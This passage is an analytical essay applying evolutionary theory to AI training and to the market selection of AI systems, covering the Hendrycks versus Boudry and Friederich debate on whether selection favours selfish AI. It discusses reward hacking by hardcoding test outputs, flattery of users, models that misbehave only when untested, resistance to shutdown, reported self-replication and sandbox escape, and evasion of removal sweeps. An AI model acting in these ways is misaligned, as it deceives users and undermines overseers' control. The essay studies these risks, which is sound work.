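Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, find a closer match with evolution when they group answers by type of reasoning instead of following individual answers. They derive a replicator-style equation for each type's probability. In their model, the type of correct answer that was most probable at the start eventually takes over. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) similarly derives that correct answers gain more if they were already likely.

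Variation therefore falls as training proceeds, which can slow further learning. *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) notes that the quality of the updates depends on the diversity of the sampled answers. Variation also falls when trainers have no correct answers to check against and reward whatever most of the samples agree on. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) calls the result "selection-induced diversity collapse". It proposes letting the majority decide which answers to favour, but giving more credit to the unusual ones among them.

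Rad and colleagues' model also implies that training can't create a type of answer whose probability is zero. But a real language model gives almost any text some probability, and because all its answers depend on the same parameters, training on one question can change its answers to another. If a hard problem needs six correct steps and the model gets each right one time in ten, only one answer in a million will succeed. If training on easier problems raises the chance for each step to one in two, one answer in 64 will succeed. Selection on the easier problems then makes a good answer to the hard one more likely to arise, even if no answer to the hard one was ever selected. This is the role Godfrey-Smith gives selection in origin explanations.

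### Faulty rewards and faulty credit

S is high for whole answers if their rewards depend only on what they contain. A checker that makes random mistakes lowers S. Rad and colleagues measure the checker's reliability with J, the proportion of correct answers it accepts minus the proportion of wrong answers it accepts. If it accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, J is 0.6. In their model, correct answers still come to predominate when J is positive, but more slowly than with a perfect checker. If J is zero, there is no systematic change, and if it is negative, wrong answers come to predominate. When they trained a three-billion-parameter model to write Python programs and added artificial errors to the rewards, performance improved when J was positive and deteriorated when it was negative, as predicted.

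S can stay high even when the reward is faulty. For example, a program might pass its tests by recognizing the test cases and printing the expected outputs. Its success depends on an intrinsic feature, so S is high, although the trainers wanted a different feature.

*Credit assignment* is the problem of identifying which parts of an agent's behaviour led to the reward. GRPO's basic form does not address this problem. It gives every *token*, a word or piece of a word, the score of the whole answer, so a pointless digression in a correct answer gets the same credit as the step that solved the problem, much as a useless gene can hitchhike with a useful one.

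Suppose an answer has ten steps, each of which is right 90% of the time independently of the others, and the answer is correct only if all ten are right. About 35% of answers are then correct. A correct step appears in a wrong answer 61% of the time and is penalized for a mistake elsewhere. Differences in the quality of any one step account for only about 6% of the variance in reward. S is therefore low if the individuals are steps, even when the checker is perfect and S is high for whole answers. Queller's DNA sites raised the same difficulty, since the success of each depended on many others.

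Faulty credit slows selection among steps but doesn't necessarily stop it. In the example, good steps appear in correct answers 39% of the time and bad steps never do, so good steps gain on average. If the model varies its steps independently, the effects of the other steps cancel out over enough samples. But if a useless habit always accompanies a good step, more samples will not separate their effects.

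An answer's length can also affect how much credit a step gets. The formula in *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* divides each answer's contribution by its number of tokens, so a token in a wrong 1,000-token answer gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in a 100-token one with the same score. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) uses a version that omits both this division and the division by the standard deviation.

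The table compares group-relative training with the agent that follows Cross's rule by repeating remembered actions. In group-relative training, the members are the sampled answers, and for the agent, they are its performances.

| Feature | Cross's rule with remembered actions | Group-relative training |
|---|---|---|
| H | High: a repeated action is the same action as its parent | Undefined: all the answers in a group contribute to one merged update |
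| V | Low: the list of actions is fixed, and one tends to take over | High at first, since a model can write almost anything, but it often falls during training |
| C | Undefined: the actions are separate alternatives with no small steps between them | Low: changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong |
| S | High if payoffs depend on the action alone | High for whole answers with a reliable checker, low for single steps |
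| α | High: one action's gain in probability is a loss to the others | High: answers compete for probability, and normalization adds competition within each group |
| Direction of variation | Undirected: the rule adds no new actions | Directed: the model draws on earlier training to propose answers |

The agent that remembers its actions has clear parents and offspring, but selection can't build anything new because the agent's list of actions is fixed. A language model can produce new and complex answers, though much of their complexity comes from what the model learned before the group was sampled. The answers leave no offspring of their own, and gradient descent rather than copying carries the effects of success into the next round.

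## AI systems copied and selected in a market

Selection can also act on AI systems after training, when companies and their customers decide which ones to use, copy and build on. The AI safety researcher Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that natural selection will act on AI systems through such decisions and will tend to favour harmful ones. His argument runs as follows:

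1. AI systems vary. Companies, armies and individuals have different needs, so they will use many systems with different goals and abilities.
2. New systems retain features of earlier ones. Developers may copy a system, modify it, or train a new one with methods and data that worked before.
3. Some systems spread more than others, because people use, copy or imitate them more.
4. AI systems therefore meet Lewontin's conditions, and natural selection acts on them.
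5. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour.
6. If competition is strong enough to weaken safety measures, the most influential AI systems will therefore tend to be selfish.

Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends this. An AI that takes over a task and leaves a person jobless is often selfish in this sense. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, also calls AIs selfish if they help people build more intelligent AIs that happen to be harder to interpret.

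He gives several reasons to expect selfish systems to win. An agent told never to break the law has fewer options than one that only has to avoid getting caught, so it may earn its owner less. The usual causes of cooperation would give people little protection. Animals often help relatives, or partners who can return the favour, but AIs would be more closely related to one another than to us, and very capable ones would eventually gain little from our help. AIs could also pass through many generations in the time humans take to produce one.

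### Domesticated and feral AI

In *The Selfish Machine?* (*Philosophical Studies*), the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems meet the minimal conditions but deny that selfishness follows. In their view, the selection that tends to produce selfish creatures is blind, meaning that no agent with foresight chooses who reproduces. They think Hendrycks starts with a broad definition of natural selection and draws a conclusion that holds only for the blind kind. They use Godfrey-Smith's space to show how far AI development may be from paradigm cases.

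One difference from biological evolution is how new variants arise. Computers occasionally make errors when they copy files, but Boudry and Friederich find it unclear whether most new variants would come from such errors or from deliberate changes by designers. They also expect large leaps, because engineers partly understand what they are building and can replace a whole design at once, whereas biological evolution mostly proceeds by small changes.

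Another difference is that AI developers borrow from one another, so a new system can descend from several developers' systems. Hendrycks requires only some similarity between earlier and later systems, but selection needs new systems to resemble their own predecessors more than they resemble other earlier systems, and borrowing reduces that difference. Suppose a new model's score for some trait is one-fifth its predecessor's score plus four-fifths the industry average. Heritability is then 0.2, and a model 10 points above average has a successor only 2 points above average.

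Borrowing does not prevent harmful traits from spreading, though. If developers borrow mainly from the most successful models, a trait can reach the whole industry faster than it could through separate lines of descent. Bacteria also exchange genes across lineages, and they still evolve resistance to antibiotics.

Boudry and Friederich put most weight on human control of reproduction, the usual test of whether an animal is domesticated. Breeders decide which dogs mate, but most house cats choose their own partners, so cats are only partly domesticated. Domesticated animals go *feral* when they escape this control. Boudry and Friederich consider AI systems domesticated by this test because developers decide which ones to build, release and withdraw. OpenAI's GPT-4, for example, did not produce its successor by making varied copies of itself and competing with other models in the wild.

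Dogs meet Lewontin's conditions, yet many breeds are meek because people killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from mating. But domestication does not guarantee safety, because the traits that evolve depend on what the breeders want. People have also bred fighting dogs, and an army might select AI weapons for lethality.

### Human choice and the original axes

The reply is that AI development is less Darwinian than biological evolution and that it need not favour selfishness. Dog breeding suggests that the second claim does not depend on the first. The scores below are rough judgements.

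| Feature | Dog breeding | AI models in a market |
|---|---|---|
| H | High: puppies inherit much of their parents' appearance and temperament | High for copies of a model, medium for new versions |
| V | High: dogs differ greatly in size, looks and behaviour | Medium: there are few leading models, but many modified versions |
| C | High: a slightly meeker dog is usually slightly more acceptable | Medium: a small lead in quality may win a few customers or most of them |
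| S | High: breeders choose dogs largely for the dogs' own traits | Medium: quality matters, but so do marketing and what customers already use |
| α | High: breeders have room for only so many dogs | High if customers need only one model, lower in a growing market |
| Direction of variation | Mostly undirected: breeders cannot choose which mutations occur | Strongly directed: developers plan most changes |

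Human choice does not by itself lower any of the five original scores. It can raise S, since a breeder who always picks the meekest puppies leaves less to luck. Boudry and Friederich therefore need new axes. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry (2025) summarizes their argument and describes a second space, which runs from random to directed variation, from blind to guided selection, and from bottom-up to top-down design. This space resembles those Dennett used for deliberate design in culture.

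Directed variation reduces how much of an improvement selection explains, but guided selection need not. A breeder who waits for useful mutations and accumulates them over many generations relies on selection as much as natural evolution does, so breeding can be a paradigm process in Godfrey-Smith's sense. A breeder has foresight and can stop breeding for a trait that turns out to be harmful. But whether a population becomes docile or selfish depends on which members have more offspring, and either docile or selfish members can have more anywhere in the space. The comparison with dogs is therefore a good reply to Hendrycks's fifth premise, but it depends little on the grading of populations.

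Boudry and Friederich also use "selfish" differently from Hendrycks. For them, an AI agent is selfish to the extent that its own survival is an unconditional goal, regardless of what its designers want. In Hendrycks's sense, an AI that replaces a worker can be selfish while doing exactly what its buyer wants. Evidence that such systems spread would therefore not show that they resist human control.

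### Traits that no buyer wants

Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that market competition can produce outcomes nobody intended. This can happen when buyers cannot see one of a system's traits. Hendrycks points out that a system may spread by appearing useful without being so, for example by telling users what they want to hear. A customer who wants honest answers but cannot check them may choose a system that flatters them.

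An unwanted trait can also spread because it comes with a useful one. Early AI programs such as the chess computer Deep Blue followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Developers moved to neural networks because they performed better, even though they are much harder to understand. Opacity spread along with the better performance, though few buyers can have wanted it for its own sake.

Other traits may help a system stay in use. Hendrycks compares a system that is easy to deactivate with one so integrated into daily operations that its owner is reluctant to remove it. Suppose the two kinds start out equally common, and each year owners keep 80% of the easily deactivated systems and 90% of the integrated ones. If they buy replacements in proportion to what is still in use, integrated systems will make up 76% of the total after ten years, even if every owner would have preferred the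 other kind.

Boudry and Friederich answer with cases where competition did not erode safety. Flying became much safer although airlines competed for passengers, and nuclear power became one of the safest energy sources. Costly settlements over security failures before the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. However, flattery by an AI system and dependence on it are harder for customers and regulators to detect than an aircraft crash, and customers may even enjoy them.

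Boudry and Friederich concede that AI has a wider range of uses than reactors and is more opaque. They reply that plant breeders also worked without understanding genes, and mention potato varieties that became poisonous when a dormant gene reactivated. This example supports the worry as much as the reply, because breeders' control over reproduction did not prevent a trait that nobody wanted.

Developers can still counteract the market. Suppose two models have equal market shares and score 20 and 40 for flattery, an average of 30. If customers prefer the more flattering model and its share rises to 60%, the average rises to 32, so the selection term of the Price equation is 2. If both developers then retrain their models and reduce flattery by 10 points, the transmission term is −10 and the average falls to 22. If they instead train the next versions to please customers, the transmission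 term could also be positive. The outcome here depends less on how strongly customers select than on how developers respond.

### Evolvable AI and the breeder scenario

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels renewed the warning in *Evolvable AI*. They call AI evolvable if its components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish *breeder* scenarios, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from *ecosystem* scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment.

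The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* argues that breeding AI is not safe enough. Farmers selected for traits that did not affect their ability to control an animal's reproduction, but developers select AI for cognitive ability, which may make a system better at deceiving people and escaping control.

In the May 2026 essay *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replies that chess computers have far surpassed human players without becoming harder to control. This is weak evidence, because a chess program can only choose moves. An agent that can write software and use the internet has abilities that could help it evade control, though it would also need some tendency to do so.

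Boudry argues that a desire for self-preservation or dominance would have to come from programmers or from thousands of generations of blind selection. Yet he also says that language models produce deceptive text because they learned from human writing. If so, training could also produce some selfish behaviour, and selection would only have to make it common. This would be a distribution explanation, and it can require far fewer generations than building the behaviour from nothing. The behaviour would still have to be stable enough for later versions to inherit it, and a model that plays a villain in one story may not behave like one elsewhere.

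Müller and his co-authors also object that selection does not end when a company releases a model. Users can modify models whose weights are public, platforms may favour whatever holds people's attention, and criminals may want models that attack computers. Boudry compares these selectors to the many farmers who bred crops and dogs in different directions, and he thinks their differing aims make it less likely that all AIs will evolve towards selfishness. This is plausible for traits on which the selectors disagree, but it does not apply to a trait that helps a system spread regardless of what its users want, such as being hard to remove.

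The exchange continued in *PNAS*. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that people will have to evaluate complex AI systems by their behaviour, and that such tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry answers in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders have always judged animals by their visible traits.

Suppose that out of 1,000 candidate models, 900 behave well, 90 misbehave openly and 10 misbehave only when nobody is testing them. Testing removes the 90, which raises the share of models that misbehave covertly from 1% to only 1.1%. The only bad models left are those 10, and they will not become common unless they have some other advantage.

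Hendrycks had made a similar point in an appendix to his 2023 paper, arguing that selfish traits are hard to remove by artificial selection from agents that understand their situation, and that competitors may build fitter, more selfish agents anyway. Boudry and Friederich object that an agent would hide selfish motives only if it already had them, so deception cannot explain where they came from. They are right about where the motives came from, but selection could still preserve selfish motives that arose by accident in training.

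In his July 2026 essay, Boudry adds that a deployed language model has no stake in deceiving anyone, because its spread does not depend on whether the deception succeeds. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier agreement that the market preserves successful AIs and weeds out others. If a model keeps customers by misleading them, and its developer bases the next version on it, its success at misleading people affects what spreads. This can happen without the model having any desire to spread, just as a moth can benefit from deceptive wing markings without such a desire.

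### Reproduction without supervision

The two sides agree about feral AI. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI systems could evolve to seek dominance and resist being switched off if they copied themselves without supervision, varied, and competed for resources over many generations. They add that very intelligent systems might instead plan their own evolution, in which case selection would not be blind even though humans had lost control of it.

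AI systems already have some of the abilities they would need to become feral. Müller and his co-authors report that AI systems have replicated themselves without explicit prompting, and that some have exploited weaknesses in other computers to make unauthorized copies. A reader commenting on Boudry's July essay cites a recent incident in which an agent system running on OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. To be feral in the evolutionary sense, a system must escape and also leave lasting copies that differ and pass on their differences.

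*Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) describes a language model that reproduced with heritable variation in a controlled environment. The environment supplied execution, training and sampling, so the model was a scaffolded reproducer, like a virus. Selection made the model better at copying itself, but most mutations were lethal because they fell mainly in its code, so C was low. A lineage that copies itself perfectly also stops evolving, because H is too high. These problems would slow a feral population too, unless its members could edit their own code well enough to avoid most lethal changes.

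Trying to remove feral systems could make them harder to remove, just as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose one copy in 1,000 is evasive, and each sweep deletes 99% of ordinary copies but only half of the evasive ones. Evasive copies make up about 5% of the survivors after one sweep and 71% after two. The two sweeps delete more than 99.9% of all copies, so the danger is that the survivors will multiply again. Müller and his co-authors want people to keep complete, centralized control over AI reproduction. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, but he expects that some will eventually escape and that defenders will contain them, as they have contained computer viruses.

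Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose a way to detect the change before it becomes dangerous. They would check a system for five properties:

- It can create new instances of itself.
- Its prompts, memories, tools or code persist and pass to later versions.
- Something changes them, such as fine-tuning or self-modification.
- Rewards, market success or survival favour some variants over others.
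- It has access to outside resources, such as web browsers and cloud computers.

Developers would also record the descent of prompts, memories and modified models. These records would help researchers measure H by showing which systems are the parents of which.

### Humans and AI as one individual

*Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (Rainey and Hochberg, 2025) raises the possibility that humans and AI might instead become parts of a single evolving unit. A press release from Informationsdienst Wissenschaft describes a future in which humans supply reproduction and energy while AI acts as an information centre. It notes that AI already influences people's choice of partners and their access to education and jobs.

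Computer scientist Joanna Bryson rejects such biological metaphors for engineered systems. In *Engineering and Responsibility* (2025), she argues that people have a different kind of responsibility for what they engineer than for what evolves. Her objection leaves open whether partnerships between humans and AI could form a Darwinian population.

Partnerships between humans and AI systems would form a new, higher-level unit of selection only if the partnerships themselves reproduced and met the minimal conditions. Growing dependence would not be enough. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* distinguishes the emergence of such a unit from changes in how information is stored and transmitted.

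At present, humans and AI are closer to the ants and acacias, because they reproduce separately. Children do not regularly inherit their parents' AI systems. They usually start with whatever models are available when they grow up, as young squid start with whatever bacteria are around them. A family might one day pass on a personal AI that had adapted to the family over generations. If such families raised more children because of their AI, selection could begin to act on the partnership as a whole.

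## Whether a more Darwinian process is more of an optimizer

Godfrey-Smith's grading of populations is not also a grading of optimizers, if an optimizer is any process that reliably improves some measure. People often call evolution an optimizer because it produced eyes, wings and immune systems. If it optimizes because its populations are Darwinian, then populations nearer the paradigm corner should optimize more, and a process without a population should hardly optimize at all. However, some strong optimizers have no population, and some paradigm populations make themselves worse off.

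### A strong optimizer without a population

Gradient descent fails even the minimal conditions, but it is much faster than many processes that meet them.

Suppose a network has 1,000 parameters, and its loss is half its squared distance from the best possible network. With a learning rate of 0.5, gradient descent halves that distance in one step. In a simple Darwinian lineage, each trial adds a small random mutation to every parameter, and the mutant survives only if its loss is lower. Even if the mutations are always the ideal size, each trial shortens the distance by about 0.02% on average, so halving it takes about 3,400 trials. Calculating the gradient takes only about as much computation as a few trials.

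The lineage scores well on the original axes because offspring closely resemble their parent, the landscape is smooth, and success depends entirely on a network's own parameters. The lineage is slow because its variation is undirected, whereas the gradient supplies a change that points towards the best network. The gradient's advantage depends on a useful slope to follow, so testing random variants may work better for a model whose parameters are whole numbers.

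### Selection that lowers mean fitness

The inference also fails in the other direction. Suppose each animal in a large population spends some effort, x, watching for predators, where x is between 0 and 1. Everyone benefits from the watching, but only the animal that does it pays the cost. If m is the population's average effort, an animal's number of offspring is:

W = 1 + 3m − x

When every animal makes the full effort, each has three offspring. An animal in that population that makes no effort has four, because it gets the same protection without contributing to it. Whatever the others do, making no effort gives an animal one extra offspring. Selection therefore drives x from 1 to 0, and mean fitness falls from 3 to 1.

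This can happen quickly. If 99% of the animals start out making the full effort, the rest make none, and offspring copy their parents exactly, the two types are about equally common after 14 generations. After 19 generations, fewer than 1% of the animals keep watch.

The population can be a paradigm Darwinian one, with almost perfect inheritance and rare mutations that supply variation. C is high because a small change in x brings only a small change in W, and S is high because all the differences in reproduction come from the animals' own effort. We can make α high by treating W as the number of eggs and supposing that only a fixed number of the young find places to live. This population could be evolving better eyes while its mean fitness fell.

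The Price equation shows how selection for fitter animals can lower mean fitness. When the two types are equally common, those that watch have 1.5 offspring, the others have 2.5, and the mean is 2. If we treat fitness, W, as the trait, the selection term is +0.125, because animals with a higher W leave more offspring. But the share of animals that watch falls from 50% to 37.5%, so every offspring has 0.375 fewer offspring than its parent had. Mean fitness therefore falls by 0.25, to 1.75.

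The fitness W for a given x changes here as the population changes. A network's training loss function is often fixed, so progress at one step does not make the same network score worse at the next.

The result reverses if the animals live in groups of identical relatives and only their own group benefits from their watching. Each animal's companions then watch as much as it does, so W = 1 + 2x, and selection raises mean fitness from 1 to 3. More generally, if a proportion r of an animal's companions share its value of x and the rest are random, watching spreads when 3r is greater than 1. This is an example of Hamilton's rule, which W. D. Hamilton proposed to explain how help that lowers the helper's own fitness can evolve.

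Inheritance and variation can be the same whether or not relatives live together. S may be lower when they do, because each animal's success then depends partly on its companions. Mean fitness can rise in the population with the lower S and fall in the one with the higher S, because it depends more here on who interacts with whom than on any of the five features.

### Whether selection maximizes anything

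In 1930 Ronald Fisher published his fundamental theorem of natural selection, which equates the rate of increase in mean fitness with the *additive genetic variance* in fitness. This is the part of the variation in fitness that comes from adding up the average effects of individual genes. A variance can't be negative, so the theorem seems to prove that mean fitness never falls under selection.

In 1972 Price proposed a different reading of the theorem, which Birch's *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness* explains for a population with separate generations. On this reading, the theorem covers only the part of the change in mean fitness that equals the additive variance divided by mean fitness. When half the animals in the example keep watch, the variance is 0.25 and mean fitness is 2, so the theorem gives +0.125. This matches the selection term and leaves out the loss of 0.375.

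Some theorists say that the part of the change in mean fitness measured by Fisher's theorem is the change due to selection. Birch disagrees, because selection can also cause the part that the theorem leaves out. In the example, selection alone made watching rarer and so reduced everyone's protection. Okasha suggested that the theorem describes selection in a constant environment, where a gene's "environment" includes the other genes in the population. Birch replies that selection can't keep this environment constant in such cases, because it acts by changing how common different genes are.

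Mean fitness can fall even when an animal's fitness does not depend on what others do. In 1964 Patrick Moran described a population in which interactions between two genes cause this. Sexual reproduction keeps making new combinations of genes, so a gene that helps a parent in one combination may harm its offspring in another.

Birch separates four claims about maximization. The first two are that mean fitness is at a maximum when evolution stops, and that selection pushes it upwards until then. The other two are that evolution stops when all individuals have the best available trait, and that selection moves the population towards that point. Only the two claims about individuals hold for the watching animals, since making no effort is always best for the animal that does it.

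Either kind of maximization can occur without the other. *Adaptation, Fitness and the Selection-Optimality Links* (Okasha and Paternotte 2014) points to games in which the outcome with the highest mean fitness is not the best one for every type of player.

The biologist Alan Grafen holds that a fall in mean fitness does not count against fitness optimization as most biologists understand it. In *The simplest formal argument for fitness optimization*, Grafen (2008) points out that a biologist who calls the shape of an eye optimal is comparing shapes that an animal could have, not possible mixtures of genes in a population. He proves several links between the Price equation and the problem of choosing the fittest trait from a given set. One is that if every individual already has the best trait in the set, selection has no fitness differences to act on and would not favour any alternative in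 the set that appeared.

Birch discusses an example Grafen raised. Suppose individuals with one copy each of two gene variants, A and B, have the best trait, and the whole population is AB. Everyone is optimal, so Grafen's link applies. But if they mate at random, only half their offspring will be AB, while a quarter will be AA and a quarter BB. The population does not stay optimal because parents can't reliably pass on the best trait, which is a failure of inheritance rather than of selection.

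Grafen's links also leave open whether a population approaches the best trait at all. In some populations, as in rock-paper-scissors, each of three types beats one of the others and loses to the third, so each spreads in turn without any lasting improvement. Biologists have found such cycles in lizards and bacteria.

The biologist Peter Hammerstein defends a more limited claim. He compares an evolving population to a streetcar that may make several temporary stops before its final one. Genetic obstacles can hold a population at a poor compromise, but new mutations may eventually remove them. At the final stop, each individual does as well as it can, given what the others do. Birch accepts this only if the environment stays the same long enough and mutations can remove the obstacles. He suggests that when biologists find a nearly optimal trait, they should ask which special conditions allowed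 selection to produce it.

Okasha reached a similar conclusion in the 2018 book *Agents and Goals in Evolution*. According to Wilson's review of the same title, Okasha finds no theoretical justification for the general claim that selection maximizes fitness. Biologists who expect organisms to be well adapted therefore need evidence that they are. So we can't assume that even a paradigm population maximizes anything until we know how its members mate, interact and inherit their traits.

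### Adaptation without agents

Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book criticizes the idea that evolution is a contest between agents pursuing goals, such as genes trying to spread. In the exchange between Dennett and colleagues, he says he is not criticizing selection, adaptation or optimality. So he can accept that selection produces nearly optimal eyes while denying that anything was trying to produce them.

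Dennett thinks asking who or what benefits is central to all evolutionary thinking. Godfrey-Smith answers with a model by Jeffrey Fletcher and Michael Doebeli. In the model, some asexual organisms carry gene A and others carry gene B, and each gene makes a chemical that helps neighbours. An organism with both genes dies, and one with neither gives no help. If A carriers live among B carriers, and organisms with neither gene live among their own kind, both helpful genes can spread, even though carriers never help others with the same gene. A biologist looking for a gene that benefits from its own help would not find one, and might wrongly expect the helping to disappear.

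Queller defends thinking of genes as agents because it gives quick answers. Suppose a gene gives its bearer's full sibling one extra offspring but leaves a half sibling with three fewer. An individual shares half its genes by descent with a full sibling and a quarter with a half sibling. Weighted by these fractions, the gain is 1/2 and the loss is 3/4, so selection will not favour the gene. A full genetic model would take much longer. Queller adds that the shortcut does not work for drift and can mislead if the biologist doesn't know how the genes produce the trait.

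Okasha distinguishes the products of evolution from the process. It can be useful to describe a bird as choosing the best place to feed, because its behaviour is flexible and directed at a result. It doesn't follow that the selection that shaped the bird was choosing or aiming at anything.

### What the axes still predict

These objections leave intact the weaker claim that, among processes that work by reproduction, H, C and S help to predict whether improvements will accumulate. Eigen's threshold illustrates this for H, the NK model illustrates it for C, and the networks copied because of lucky test scores illustrate it for S. None of these examples depends on an overall score for how Darwinian a process is.

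The claim is about traits that help their bearers reproduce, which need not be good for the population. A forest tree grows a tall trunk largely to avoid being shaded by other trees. If all the trees were half as tall, they could get about the same light while using less energy and material to grow. The trunk is a complex adaptation, and selection can keep improving it even though the competition makes the forest worse off.

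Birch (2019), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Criterion for Improvement*, distinguishes using fitness to predict which genes will become more common from using it as the standard for judging whether organisms have improved. In the population of watching animals, W correctly predicts that the lazier type will spread, but average W falls as that type takes over. Success under selection therefore does not guarantee improvement by every standard.

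The restriction to processes that work by reproduction also matters, because H is important when a population can keep an improvement only by passing it on to offspring. Gradient descent keeps improvements in the same network, so it does not need offspring. Continuity (C) helps both kinds of process, because gradient descent also depends on small changes having predictable effects. A high C is therefore evidence that gradual improvement is possible, but not that the improvement is Darwinian.

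### A verdict, a score or a profile

Judging whether a process is an optimizer is useful only if people agree on a definition. *Defining optimization* treats finding one as an open research problem, and two well-known proposals in AI safety are based on different features.

In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting states towards a much smaller set of target states, and continues to do so when disturbed. His first example is a program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent. If someone changes the program's current estimate from 1.3 to 3, later steps bring it back towards 1.414. But the program doesn't recover from every change. With the step size in Flint's code, an estimate of −3 leads to −1.414 instead, and an estimate of 100 makes later estimates grow without limit.

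By Flint's definition, the watching animals are also an optimizing system. As long as mutations supply some variation, the population moves towards zero effort from any starting point and returns there if someone adds more watchful animals. Its target state is the one with the lowest mean fitness. A population in the simplest version of rock-paper-scissors is not an optimizing system, because if something disturbs its cycle, it moves to a different cycle and stays there, like a satellite pushed into a new orbit.

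In 2019, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger and his colleagues defined an optimizer more narrowly, as a system that searches internally through possibilities, such as plans, for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A chess program that compares possible moves is a clear example. Natural selection is not an optimizer in this sense, because no part of a population stores the objective. A human who makes plans may therefore qualify more clearly than the evolutionary process that produced humans. Hubinger and his colleagues do, however, use evolution as an example of an outer process that produced optimizers.

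A single score would allow degrees but hide which features are missing. Suppose one population scores 1 on H, 1 on C and 0 on S, while another scores 0.6 on all three. The first has the higher average, 0.67 to 0.6, although reproduction in it is pure luck and selection can't build anything. Multiplying the scores would correctly put the second first, but would still be only a guess about how the features combine. Neither method can score gradient descent, because its H and S are undefined.

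A profile lists a process's scores separately. The table gives the profile of each process already discussed and what that process tends to improve.

| Process | Darwinian population? | H | C | S | What tends to improve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog breeding | Yes, can be paradigm | High | High | High | Traits that breeders choose |
| Genetic algorithm | Yes, can be near paradigm | High | Varies | High if scores are exact | The score of the solutions |
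| Population-based training | At least minimal | High | Medium | High if scores are reliable | The networks' scores, mostly through gradient descent |
| Program search with a language model | At least minimal when good programs become parents | Medium | Low to medium | High for exact scores | The score of the best program |
| Cross's rule with remembered actions | Minimal | High | Undefined | High if payoffs depend on the action alone | The average payoff from a fixed list of actions |
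| AI models in a market | At least minimal | Medium to high | Medium | Medium | Appeal to customers and developers |
| Engineered technology | Depends on whether designs have clear parents | Medium | Medium | Medium | Performance and sales |
| Word forms | Depends on whom speakers copy | High | Medium | Low | Fit with the language, if anything |
| Evolution strategies | Marginal | Undefined | High | High | The score of the central network |
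| Group-relative training | Marginal | Undefined | Low | High with a reliable checker | The share of answers that the checker accepts |
| Gradient descent | No | Undefined | High | Undefined | The loss on the training data |

Processes near the top of the table are not generally stronger optimizers than those near the bottom. Gradient descent, in the last row, makes most of the changes to the weights in population-based training. Evolution strategies can improve the central network even when every variant is worse than its parent. The processes are also hard to rank at all because the last column lists different measures, such as a model's appeal to customers and its loss on training data.

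Flint grades optimizing systems by how large a disturbance they can withstand, whether one part clearly does the optimizing, and how easily a small change would give the system a different target. Programmers can redirect gradient descent by changing the loss, and breeders can redirect selection by choosing different animals, but redirecting a wild population usually means changing its surroundings. None of Flint's three features is among Godfrey-Smith's axes, so a high score on one set doesn't imply a high score on the other.

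### From human evolution to trained AI

People sometimes use human evolution to predict what AI training will produce. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* reconstructs one such argument:

1. Evolution is like a loss function on which someone trains a model.
2. Human beings do not want to minimize that loss. In other words, they do not aim to maximize their genetic fitness.
3. Therefore, AI systems will not want to minimize the loss on which people train them.

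The essay's objection that evolution is not a person and has no goals is not enough by itself, because gradient descent has no goals either. The relevant question is whether AI training also has the features that produced human motives.

Steven Byrnes, in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, distinguishes an outer algorithm from the inner one that it edits. When programmers train an AI to play Pac-Man, the outer algorithm is usually gradient descent and the inner one plays the game. In human evolution, natural selection was the outer algorithm and the inner one ran in the brain. But the brain also learns, and Byrnes expects people to design the learning algorithms of advanced AI directly instead of finding them through an evolution-like search. If so, the programmers' work most closely resembles evolution, and training most closely resembles a person's learning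 during life. Systems that rewrite their own methods of improvement make this division less clear.

Pope (2023) goes further in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted sudden rise in AI abilities that AI safety methods would not keep up with. Supporters of the prediction often point to how quickly humans developed technology after millions of years of slow evolution.

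Pope explains the human case by how much learning survives death. If a brain makes two updates per second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a generation of 20 years. In most animals, death erases what they have learned, but human culture preserves some of it. Even if only one part in 10,000 survives, Pope estimates that culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution. In his view, AI training has no comparable lost learning to recover, because developers do not run billions of steps of learning between the steps of an outer process and then delete the results.

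The estimate is very rough, since one update in a brain may not be comparable to one generation of selection. Some other animals learn skills from one another, so the human change may have been less abrupt than Pope suggests. But his main point does not depend on the exact numbers. An argument from a sudden release of stored-up learning needs something like the bottleneck, but ordinary gradient descent preserves what the network learned at earlier steps. Pope accepts that AI progress could still become very fast by a different mechanism, for example if AI systems improve AI research.

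He also denies that human motives are evidence about AI motives. Because people's brains learn throughout life, he compares ancestral and modern people to two separate training runs, rather than to one system trained in one environment and then moved to another. This reply works well for learned motives but less well for inborn ones, such as a taste for sugar. Selection shaped that taste under earlier conditions, and it now leads people to eat foods their ancestors never encountered.

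The writer Kaj Sotala takes a third position, arguing that genetic fitness is a measure of how strongly selection favours a trait, not a goal of selection. Selection favoured particular motives, such as wanting sex and caring for children, and most people still have them even though humans have become much more capable. He therefore reads human evolution as weak evidence that an AI could keep the values it learned in training as it became more capable.

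The example of the watching animals supports the first part of Sotala's argument, because selection there does not push towards any fixed level of fitness. But his hopeful conclusion carries over to AI only if training produces motives as stable as inborn human drives, and we can't establish that from human evolution.

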